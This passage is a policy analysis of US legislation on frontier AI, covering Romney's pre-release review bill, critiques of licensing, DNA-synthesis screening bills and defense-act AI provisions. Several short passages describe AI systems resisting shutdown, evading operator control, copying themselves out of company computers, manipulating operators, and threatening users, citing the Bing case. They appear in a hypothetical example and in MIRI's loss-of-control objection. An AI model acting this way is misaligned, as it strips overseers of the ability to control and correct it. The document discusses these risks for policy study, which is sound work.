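The sponsors chose the Commerce Department from the four possible overseers. The department would have 180 days to open an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience. The Office could hire and pay up to 50 employees outside the usual civil service rules, which would help it compete with AI companies for engineers. It would need experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The bill does not list chemistry, but the under secretary could add it. The bill authorizes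 $50 million, about five times CAISI's yearly funding, but does not specify how many years the money should last.

Within a year of enactment, the Office would design a test for developers to run on every covered model before release. The sponsors call it a "take-home test" because developers would run it themselves and send in the results. It would measure uplift, meaning how far a model raises CBRN and cyber risks above a baseline, defined as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a covered frontier model. That baseline includes help from smaller AI models, which the bill does not cover. As small models improved, the baseline would rise, and a large model could pass the test because small models already offered equally dangerous help.

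The developer would then notify the Office, which could choose whether to review the model. The Office would have to finish any review within 90 days of accepting the notice. Officials would grade the test results against a standard rubric, ask for more material if they needed it, and decide whether the safeguards were sufficient. They would have five more days to inform the developer. If they found "insufficiently mitigated" CBRN or cyber risks to national security, they could prohibit the release but would have to explain why. The developer could demand a second review, which the Office would have to finish within 90 days. The developer could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 90 days to decide.

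According to Senator Maggie Hassan, the bill ensures a "presumption of approval". The phrase isn't in the bill, but the procedure mostly works that way. Under the April framework, a developer needed the overseer's approval before releasing a model, while under the bill it could go ahead unless the Office objected. An overworked regulator would therefore have delayed releases under the framework but let them through under the bill.

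The bill does not expressly require a developer to wait while the Office completes a review. The Secretary could set timelines by regulation, and a waiting period would be essential for openly released models. Otherwise a developer could publish one on the first day of a 90-day review, and a later ban would come too late.

The Senate bill provides for up to ten years in prison for anyone who knowingly releases a prohibited model, and fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking any of its rules.

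The bill dropped two other parts of the framework, the requirement that developers notify the government before training a model and the tiered licenses. Without those tiers, the Office could allow or prohibit a release but would have no express power to approve a model for vetted customers only. During training, developers would have to follow two sets of standards and report on how they did so. One covers red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model produce dangerous results, and the other covers protecting the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it.

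The bill also changed the framework's hardware rules. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have to check the identity of foreign customers, including their name, internet address, true owners and the place where they would use the product, and report transactions that might threaten national security. The framework would have had them report all large purchases, whoever the buyer was, but the bill drops that requirement. It also treats anyone in the United States as a "United States person", whatever their nationality, so a terrorist renting computers from within the country would not have to go through these checks. The bill sets no minimum size for a transaction, so a foreign business renting a little online storage might have to prove who owned it unless the Office wrote an exemption.

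Owners of the largest data centers would report only their names and the locations of the buildings. Officials would then know where someone could train a frontier model, but not who was training one.

### Three invented models

Three hypothetical models illustrate the definition. The first is a large general-purpose chatbot that might help a novice make a chemical weapon. The second is a specialized biology model that might help an expert design a pathogen. The third is a smaller general-purpose agent that can run programs and use the internet without supervision, and might evade its operator's control.

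| | Large chatbot | Biology model | Small agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | 3 × 10^26 | 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Above the compute threshold? | Yes | No | No |
| Right type of model? | Yes, general-purpose | Yes, designed for biology | Yes, general-purpose |
| Duties during training | Red-teaming and security standards | None | None |
| Duties before release | Test results and notice to the Office | None | None |
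| Can the Office block it? | Yes, for CBRN or cyber risks | No | No |

The bill covers only the chatbot, starting with the standards that apply during training. If the Office rejects the chatbot, rejects it again on a second review, and the company then appeals, the bill's deadlines allow the process to take up to 280 days, or about nine months, plus any time the company spends on improvements. If the Office doesn't open a review, the company can release the chatbot after sending in its test results and notice.

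The bill doesn't cover the biology model, even though it is the right type, because its developer used only a hundredth of the computation needed to qualify. A year later, Jassi Pannu complained to the House that policymakers had neglected such models, a complaint that applies to this bill. The biology model might be covered if its developer had made it by fine-tuning the large chatbot, since the total computation would arguably include the chatbot's training. The bill has no rule for counting computation in that case.

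The agent is harder to deal with, because enlarging it would let the Office address only some of its risks. If its developer slightly more than doubled the computation, the agent would be covered, and the Office could require a test of whether it could help someone break into a computer network. But the Office could not require a test of whether the agent would resist being shut down, or block its release solely because it resisted shutdown.

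### The objection about loss of control

Seven months before the bill appeared, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) called the framework an "excellent first step" in its response to Romney's office, but argued that malicious users were only one source of extreme risk.

MIRI argued that developers understand too little about the inner workings of general-purpose models to predict how they will behave in new situations. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, which Microsoft had never intended. The harm was minor, but a more capable model acting on its own might launch a cyberattack to get more resources, copy itself out of the company's computers, or manipulate its operators. This could happen with a well-meaning user, or inside the company before anyone applied for a license. MIRI therefore wanted tests for this kind of behavior from the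 training stage onward. It also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily committed to monitoring these risks.

MIRI accepted that tests of a model's autonomy would be difficult. Experts can test for misuse by choosing a dangerous task and seeing whether a person can do it with the model's help. To test autonomy, they have to discover everything the model can do, and nobody had a reliable method for that.

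When the bill came out, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed it as a safeguard against both "misuse and misalignment" (MacKenzie, *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*). A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, which can lead to loss of control. If the group read the bill correctly, the sponsors had accepted MIRI's main recommendation.

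The best support for it is the definition of red-teaming, which includes a search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". But the same sentence limits the search to matters related to CBRN or cyber risks. The limit appears again in the rules for red-teaming standards, the ban on requiring tests for other risks, and the grounds for prohibiting a release. Even the baseline concerns what "a person" could do, so it provides no standard for judging what a model might do on its own.

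The word "cyber" could let the Office address some loss-of-control risks. An AI agent trying to escape its developer's computers might need to hack into others, and the Office could require a test of hacking ability, whoever might use it. MIRI noted that protecting a model's weights from theft would also make it harder for the model to copy itself. The Office would also have to study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" from advanced AI, with the first study due within three years, and it could discuss loss of control there. But a report to Congress would not stop a company from releasing an uncontrollable model, so MacKenzie's description goes well beyond what the bill would do.

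The sponsors followed MIRI's other recommendations only slightly more closely. They required some testing during development, but only for weapons and cyber risks. MIRI had also asked for outside audits because, it said, AI companies should not be "grading their own homework". The bill leaves the testing to the companies, although officials would evaluate the results and could ask for more evidence.

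MIRI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months as training methods improve. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations in December 2024 could be matched with 5 × 10^25 in August 2025 and with about 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth as many, by December 2026. MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to change the compute threshold quickly, but under the bill only Congress could change it, and the Commerce Secretary might advise on it just once every two years. By the first recommendation, developers might already have been building equally dangerous models well below the threshold.

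### The case against licensing

Some opponents objected to any government licensing, however narrow. In 2023, almost a year before the framework, Americans for Prosperity argued in *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI* that licenses would slow innovation, protect established companies from competitors and help China catch up. The "moat" was the cost of compliance, which a rich company such as Altman's OpenAI could pay more easily than a new one.

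The sponsors had a partial answer to this: a company that can afford 10^26 operations can probably afford a test and some paperwork, and the high threshold exempts nearly everyone else. The moat argument is stronger against including fine-tuners, some of whom might be small. Jon Clay of the cybersecurity firm Trend Micro told PYMNTS that other countries would probably keep moving quickly and that the United States should not hold back its own development. The bill would apply equally to a Chinese model offered to Americans, but American companies would get no such protection in other markets.

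IBM wanted Congress to rely on the courts. Chris Padilla, an IBM vice president, told reporters in June 2024 that the government should make developers and users liable for the harm their AI systems cause. He also favored open models, arguing that a large community of programmers could find dangers that a single company would miss. IBM promoted open-source AI, so it had a commercial interest in this position. It spent $5.6 million on lobbying in 2023, on AI and other issues.

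Liability works for harms that a company can pay for, but it is much less convincing for a pandemic, where the damage could exceed any company's value and the victims could not be compensated. Roll Call quoted Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who argued that waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly mean regulating too late. Padilla's argument for openness faces the problem Amodei raised in 2023, that outside programmers may well find a dangerous flaw but the developer can no longer fix it everywhere.

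Another criticism is that regulation should target large AI developers instead of particular models or uses, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. This would address a defect in the Senate bill, because the law could cover the small agent from the example if a large company built it, however much computation the company used. The law might still miss the biology model if a university or a small firm built it.

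Two criticisms of later proposals also apply here. In an article reposted by the advocacy group Encode, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use frontier models internally. Barriers to release would not address these risks, and would lengthen the time in which only the company could examine its model. The bill's training and security standards would provide some protection inside a company, but the mandatory test applied only to models that a developer wanted to release. According to the same article, if courts treat models as partly speech, requiring approval before release could conflict with the First Amendment's rule against prior restraint, which limits the government's power to block expression in advance. A power to prohibit releases could face the same challenge even without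 a license.

The Center for AI Policy supported the bill, promising "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation" in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024). The bill might have provided that security for large general-purpose models if the Office had used its power to review them. The claim of little or no cost is harder to defend for a company that would have had to wait three months to sell its main product.

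### The end of the bill

Only two weeks remained in that Congress, so the bill had almost no time to pass. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, a tracker run by the American Institute of Physics, lists no action beyond the bill's introduction. Even the Center for AI Policy admitted the day after the introduction that the bill had come too late, and called it a "blueprint for action in 2025".

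Romney did not run for reelection and left the Senate in January 2025. His four cosponsors remained, but none appears to have reintroduced the bill in 2025 or 2026. Senators did reintroduce the milder Future of AI Innovation Act, on voluntary standards, in February 2026, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 also revived the idea of a mandatory check before release, but with different sponsors and a broader purpose. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reports that the bill would move testing to the Energy Department. Its sponsors included loss of control among the risks, as well as weapons, PYMNTS reported. Dean Ball, quoted by Reason (2025), called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Romney's bill would also have created a veto,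 but only for weapons and cyber risks.

In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted the release of some AI models without any such law. It effectively limited the deployment of Anthropic's most advanced models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, which called the result a "de facto" licensing scheme. The 2024 bill would have given a company whose model the government had blocked the right to an explanation, a second review within 90 days and an appeal.

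## Narrower bills on biosecurity, gene synthesis and terrorism

Romney's bill, S. 5616, would have set up a new office with power over AI companies. Other members shared his worry about AI and weapons but wrote narrower bills, which would have had existing agencies study the danger, police sales of synthetic DNA, improve the government's tests, or prepare for an outbreak. None would have required AI developers to do anything. Two of these bills passed the House, further than Romney's got, but neither appears to have become law.

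### Studying the danger

A week before Dario Amodei gave the Senate his forecast in July 2023, Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced two bills on AI and public health. Both sat on the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee. *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (2023), from Markey's office, linked the bills to growing warnings that AI might help people develop chemical and biological weapons. Budd said in a statement from his office that the government "must not be caught flat-footed".

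One of the two, the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, would have required the assistant secretary for preparedness and response, who handles health emergencies at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), to assess whether people could use AI to develop new pathogens, biological weapons or chemical weapons. A summary would have gone into the National Health Security Strategy, a federal planning document, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*. Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) reports that Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, led the House effort, so the bill had sponsors from both parties in both chambers. The Senate sent its version to the health committee on July 19, 2023, and Congress Docket's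 *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) lists no later action.

The bill was modest, but it raised the question of how much AI adds to the danger, which the expert witnesses could not answer that September. A federal study begun in 2023 would have given Congress its own evidence.

In February 2025, August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, proposed a similar task for the Department of Homeland Security. His Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, H.R. 1736, would require the department to assess every year how terrorist groups such as ISIS and al Qaeda use generative AI. Pfluger's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 1736*, the committee text, describes the challenges of this use as "not well understood".

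The case for the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act is only partly about weapons. Quiver Quantitative's summary of the bill lists both the development of dangerous weapons and the spread of extremist ideas. When the House passed the bill, Rep. August Pfluger's office described it as a response to online radicalization.

The two original cosponsors, Guest and Evans of Colorado, were also Republicans, so the votes are better evidence of agreement between the parties than the sponsor list. The House Homeland Security Committee approved the bill 21–0 on September 3, 2025, according to The Ripon Advance's *Pfluger’s GenAI threat assessment bill heads to full House for action*. The House passed it by voice vote under suspension of the rules on November 19. Individual positions were not recorded, but nobody forced a roll call. The Senate referred the bill to the Homeland Security and Governmental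 Affairs Committee the next day. As of September 2026, LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) showed no further action.

### Why regulate the DNA supplier?

A laboratory can send a DNA sequence to a company and receive the synthesized DNA within days. To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with a list of those linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checks who the customer is. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily, but no general law requires it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cited tests in which several American companies shipped fragments of tightly regulated viruses to home addresses without asking questions.

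Regulating these suppliers targets a later step than regulating AI models, because a person who gets a dangerous design from a model must still turn it into physical material. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls DNA synthesis the key point for intercepting misuse, because this is where a digital sequence becomes genetic material.

A check at this point applies to any design, whether it came from a chatbot, a foreign model or a scientific paper. It would also apply to designs from open models that people have already downloaded and from small biology models, which S. 5616 would not have covered.

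The duty is also easier to define. A DNA company can refuse a specific customer's order and still fill the rest, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model has to predict before release what millions of users might do with it.

Lawmakers can also support DNA screening without first agreeing on how much AI helps would-be attackers. Jeff Alstott and Dewey Murdick disagreed on that point in September 2023, but both wanted screening. If AI gives more people dangerous designs, suppliers can refuse some of their orders, and the physical step of obtaining DNA matters even more if those designs were already easy to find.

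Screening DNA orders addresses only biological threats, not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. It also misses anyone who can get a pathogen without buying DNA.

### From guidance to a mandate

In 2023 the two parties had not agreed to require gene synthesis suppliers to screen orders. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act would have required HHS to write binding screening rules and limited federal agencies and recipients of federal money to buying from suppliers that complied. Markey introduced it in the Senate with no cosponsors. Eshoo's House version had two cosponsors, both Democrats, according to The Lobby News' *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (2023). Neither version left committee.

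Budd, a Republican, did not put his name to Markey's mandate, but he was willing to ask for studies and better guidance that summer. He and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, sponsored the *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act* (2023), a milder bill that would have directed HHS to update its guidance on gene synthesis. It went to the same Senate health committee.

The Biden administration then issued a framework in 2024 that required federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screened their orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a stronger replacement and asked for a plan to also cover private buyers. His order gave Republicans in Congress a presidential policy to build on.

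In January 2026 Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, S. 3741. Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules. They would cover anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, as well as sellers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA or RNA.

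Suppliers would have to screen orders against a list that Commerce maintained and verify that customers were legitimate. They would also need a way to detect buyers who split an order among several companies. Auditors would test suppliers at random with fake orders or similar methods, and a supplier that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status. Universities with a good record could get faster review, and clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks.

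The Cotton–Klobuchar bill would let the attorney general sue an individual for up to $500,000 or a company for up to $750,000, light penalties compared with the prison terms and daily fines in S. 5616. The bill's enforcement clause refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that doesn't exist, an error that a markup would normally fix.

The phrase "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the bill. The closest reference is a nonbinding passage on the growing ability to design new sequences. In the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), the sponsors argued for stopping bad actors and keeping American leadership in biotechnology. It was an outside supporter, Americans for Responsible Innovation, that presented the bill as an answer to AI, in Rocco's *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation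 Act*. The bill is relevant to AI weapons risk because of its likely effect, but the case for it does not depend on AI.

Industry support also separates this mandate from AI licensing. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), many leading firms already follow the practices the bill would require. A mandate would help these firms because careless competitors now avoid the cost of those practices. Mehta and Hopkins warn that it could also entrench the largest suppliers, much as opponents of AI licensing said licenses would protect OpenAI. They suggest that outside screening services and public standards would make compliance cheaper for small companies.

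Even with good enforcement, screening might miss a pathogen that is not on any list, and Gregory Allen told senators in 2023 that AI might help someone design one. The bill partly addresses this by having NIST develop ways to judge unfamiliar sequences, including models that predict what a sequence does. Nobody has shown that such tools would catch every dangerous design.

The other problem is foreign supply. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Americans buy perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, so many foreign companies would adopt screening under American rules to keep those customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that such rules could plausibly cover roughly half of global orders. That would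 be a large improvement, but a buyer abroad could still look for a supplier that didn't screen.

The Senate referred S. 3741 to its Commerce Committee on the day of introduction. A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31, 2026, with sponsors from both parties, and went to Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). Both were still pending on November 12, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, published *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

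A week earlier, the White House had issued its replacement for the 2024 framework, 15 months late. Recipients of federal life sciences money must buy from certified suppliers, and violators can lose their funding for up to five years. But the policy cannot require this of privately funded buyers, who account for an estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A future president could also revise the policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in 2027.

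### Testing tools and testing models

Screening works only if the software recognizes dangerous sequences. In April 2025, Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, introduced the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, H.R. 3029. The bill would have NIST test screening methods, write technical guidance on securing databases of dangerous sequences, and bring together companies, universities and nonprofits to agree on best practices. It authorizes $5 million a year for five years, to come out of money already authorized for NIST. The yearly amount is about half of CAISI's current annual funding.

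This bill does mention AI, directing NIST to develop standards for managing biotechnology risks "associated with the use of artificial intelligence". Its supporters argued for it on both security and economic grounds in the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026). Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who managed the bill, warned that someone could assemble the genetic material of a dangerous pathogen. Salinas mentioned AI systems that design sequences, but spent more time on jobs, consumer confidence and foreign competition. She also praised Twist Bioscience, a DNA supplier in her district.

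Babin told members that the bill created no "new regulatory regime" because NIST would set standards but not enforce them. The House passed it under suspension of the rules on July 20, 2026, without a recorded vote. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the next day, the last action listed in BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025).

The Future of AI Innovation Act would build capacity to test the AI models themselves. Its sponsors are Democrats Maria Cantwell of Washington and Hickenlooper, and Republicans Todd Young of Indiana and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. CAISI would write voluntary standards and performance benchmarks. NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation would run test facilities, partly at the national laboratories, to study the "capabilities and limitations" of AI systems.

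These facilities could help measure CBRN uplift, particularly because the national laboratories have staff who understand nuclear weapons. But the sponsors did not make that argument in the announcement FedScoop reported, and Cantwell promoted the bill as a way to keep the United States ahead in innovation and competitiveness. Neither the bill's four sponsors nor the 2024 committee voice vote for its predecessor should count as support for action on weapons.

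### Preparing for an outbreak

The other bill that Markey and Budd introduced in July 2023 would have required HHS to write a strategy for public health preparedness and response in case someone misused AI, particularly for biological or chemical weapons. Such a strategy is useful even if AI adds little to the danger, because hospitals need many of the same supplies and staff whether a pathogen comes from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or nature.

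HHS already plans for pandemics, which weakens the case for a separate AI strategy. A strategy would be most useful if officials used it to prepare for something existing plans overlook, such as a pathogen designed to defeat current vaccines.

The 2023 pandemic preparedness reauthorization was a possible vehicle for such measures. LegiPlex lists it as related to the Hickenlooper–Budd bill on gene synthesis guidance, but that doesn't establish that the reauthorization included the bill's text.

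Markey and Budd later introduced a bill to prepare for public health threats from AI. When announcing the bill, Markey's office cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Chinese app DeepSeek had provided instructions for a biological attack. That report was incomplete evidence of uplift, for the same reasons as Tristan Harris's claim about Llama 2.

### Did narrower bills go further?

The table lists the main bills by how far they went.

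| Bill | Lead sponsors | Who would bear the duty | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act | Pfluger (R) | Homeland Security Department | Passed House, November 2025 |
| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act | Salinas (D), McCormick (R) | NIST | Passed House, July 2026 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Cantwell (D), Young (R) | NIST, Energy Department, National Science Foundation | Cleared Senate committee in 2024; reintroduced in 2026 |
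| AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act | Markey (D), Budd (R) | HHS | Senate committee, 2023 |
| Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act | Hickenlooper (D), Budd (R) | HHS | Senate committee, 2023 |
| Securing Gene Synthesis Act | Markey (D), Eshoo (D) | DNA suppliers and federally funded buyers | Committee in both chambers, 2023 |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Cotton (R), Klobuchar (D) | DNA suppliers and synthesizer sellers | Senate committee, 2026 |

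All three bills that advanced assigned work only to federal agencies. The bills that would have regulated companies stayed in committee, even when the companies wanted regulation. A narrow subject therefore doesn't seem to have been enough to advance a bill, and placing no duties on companies probably mattered more. Still, two of the 2023 bills assigned work only to HHS and did not advance.

The comparison is a little unfair to Cotton and Klobuchar, because their bill had been pending for less than 10 months when the Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote about it, while H.R. 3029 took about 15 months to pass the House. Both bills that passed the House also started there, and House leaders can move uncontroversial measures quickly. Neither had cleared the Senate, so the narrower bills had advanced but none had become law. Congress did enact provisions on biological data through the annual defense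 acts.

H.R. 1736 can fairly be criticized for requiring assessments that let members claim to have acted while postponing the difficult decision. The department would report every year, but officials would gain no new power to stop a dangerous model or a suspicious DNA order. The Markey–Budd assessment had the same defect, although it would have been more valuable in 2023, when nobody had published a good experiment on uplift.

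The usual reply is that regulators need knowledge and trained staff before they can write sensible rules. This argument is most convincing for H.R. 3029. Mehta and Hopkins argue that without reliable ways to measure what screening software detects, a mandate could add paperwork but little security. The new White House policy already relies on NIST to verify that software, subject to available funding.

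But Congress could build that capacity without delaying regulation. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill would have NIST develop tests while Commerce wrote the rules, with a one-year deadline and a review at least every two years after that. A study bill would be much harder to dismiss as a way of avoiding a decision if it set a similar deadline for making one.

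## What the annual defense authorization acts adopted

Most of the AI duties and deadlines that Congress has written into law are in the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and nearly all of them apply to the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, writes that most of the successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has come through this bill. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. Neither their analysis nor the Congressional Research Service's summary of the act describes a provision that requires a company to test a model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risk.

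### Why members use the defense act

Members attach AI provisions to the NDAA mainly because it is must-pass legislation. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution gave a second reason in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). He expects Trump to sign almost anything in the defense bill because Trump wants more defense spending and money for the war with Iran. However, negotiators can remove a disputed section before the bill reaches the president, as they did with an attempt to preempt state AI laws shortly before the fiscal 2026 act passed.

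The act has included weapons policy before. The Nunn-Lugar program, which helped former Soviet states secure and destroy weapons of mass destruction, began as a proposed NDAA amendment. Congress has also used the act to control what the government buys. The fiscal 2019 act effectively banned federal use of certain equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

Rules for the military are easier to add to the defense authorization bill than rules for private companies, because the Armed Services committees write the bill. Negotiators usually want the agreement of the committees with jurisdiction, such as Senate Commerce, before they include a licensing or testing requirement for AI developers.

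### From a proposal to a section

Members of Congress and outside groups start submitting proposals for the act early in the year. With Honor, a group that supports veterans in Congress, included two on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its list *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026). AGI usually means AI that could do most of the thinking people do at work. One proposal would add China's progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military. The other would make the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsible for addressing threats from AGI. The list also includes bills that House members had already introduced separately, so a bill stuck in committee can get another chance to pass.

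In the House, each Armed Services subcommittee then publishes a print of its part of the bill. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the cyber subcommittee's print from May 2026, contains bill language, which would become law if enacted, and "directive report language," in which the committee tells officials to provide briefings or reports. Officials normally comply with these directives, although they aren't part of the statute.

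The full committee then amends the bill. The House committee's markup in June 2026 lasted 14 hours and covered about 70 individual amendments, plus packages of amendments that members voted on together, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The committee approved the bill 44–12. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the Senate committee marked up its version behind closed doors over a week and voted 18–9 to advance it. Outsiders can therefore follow committee changes to a House section much more easily than changes to a Senate one.

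Members can propose more amendments when the bill reaches the floor. After both chambers have acted, negotiators from the Armed Services committees combine the two versions. They publish the final text with a joint explanatory statement describing what they kept, changed or dropped. The statement helps readers understand the law and may include further instructions to the department, but it doesn't have the same legal force. Each chamber then votes on the whole text, usually without changing it.

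The House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee print included section 1521, "Biological Data for Artificial Intelligence", among provisions on information technology and data management. The final fiscal 2026 act has a section with the same title, numbered 245, in its research and development part. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, a guide for contractors, labels section 245 as new, but the House print shows that the idea was already months old.

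GovWin IQ describes section 245 as covering requirements for biological data in AI applications, with a focus on biotechnology. The day before Trump signed the act, Jassi Pannu asked a House subcommittee for controls on the most sensitive biological data, to keep it from people who might use it to design pathogens. Section 245 is about using such data, so it does not provide the controls she requested, and it is not a DNA screening law.

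A vote for the NDAA is weak evidence of support for any one of its AI sections. The fiscal 2026 act is 1,259 pages long, and members who voted for it may have cared only about pay, ships or a base in their district. Enactment shows that the negotiators accepted a section and that nobody with enough power insisted on removing it. By contrast, the cosponsors of Romney's bill clearly wanted it, but Congress never voted on it.

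### Human control of autonomous weapons

Congress has added to its oversight of autonomous weapons over several years. The main rule is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require constant human control, so an officer might assess an area and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

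Under the directive, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the military deploys it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need". Basumallik and colleagues trace how Congress has responded in three successive acts:

- The fiscal 2024 act requires the department to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive.
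- The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports, through the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys.
- Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days of any waiver.

The notice under section 1061 must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and the waiver's expected duration. It must be unclassified, although the department can add a classified annex. These binding duties to inform Congress do not prohibit any weapon or prevent the department from weakening the directive, so Congress would still have to object or pass another law.

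Section 1061 also does not require a second notice if a waiver lasts longer than the department first predicted. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress require updates when the department extends a waiver, and regular reports on waivers with no end date.

The House bill for fiscal 2027 would go further by giving the department a year to rewrite the policy. The subcommittee print lists eight subjects for the new policy to cover, including testing, operators' ability to override a system, and accountability. The version that Basumallik and colleagues quote from the later markup would also require the policy to preserve human commanders' responsibility for the use of force and set out how to identify the people who authorize, supervise and end it.

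The Senate version is more detailed and sets stronger minimum requirements, but it does not directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether the department could still use them. In June 2026, Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, so it may finish its own revision long before the House deadline.

These provisions concern weapons that the US military builds and uses. They could reduce the chance that an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people, but they would not stop a terrorist from using a commercial chatbot to plan a biological attack.

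### Planning for advanced AI

Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 act comes closest to requiring the military to think about catastrophic risk from AI. It gave the Defense Department until April 1, 2026, to create an AI Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The members are mostly senior deputies from the military services and other parts of the Pentagon.

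The committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027. The report must forecast how advanced AI might develop, including toward AGI, and analyze how such systems would affect military operations. It must set out a policy for evaluating and adopting these systems and reducing their risks, with safeguards to preserve human decisions and prevent misuse. The committee must also study how adversaries might use advanced AI and develop ways to counter those threats.

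That assignment could include a study of AI and CBRN weapons, but the summaries of section 1535 do not list it as a required topic. The section also does not define AGI. Kraus notes that an earlier version described it as AI with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Without that definition, Pentagon officials are freer to decide which systems the committee should study.

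Congress gave this committee a broad job but no dedicated staff or budget. It is required to meet only once every three months, so it could meet just three or four times before the report is due. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy leaders will delegate the work to subordinates and leave the hard disagreements for later. As of June 30, 2026, they had found no public confirmation that the committee existed. The department had no duty to announce it, so this does not prove that the department missed the deadline to establish it.

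In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked the department for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. Such requests could matter more after January 2027, when the committee will have nothing left to deliver but will continue until December 31. It could use those 11 months to put its findings into practice, or it could do very little.

### Assessing the military's models

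Section 1533 covers AI systems the Defense Department uses or might buy. It required the department to set up a team, led by its chief digital and AI officer, by June 1, 2026. By June 1, 2027, the team must finish a standard method for assessing models, including their performance, testing, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles. The department then has until January 1, 2028, to assess all its major AI systems. The team is due to disband on December 31, 2030.

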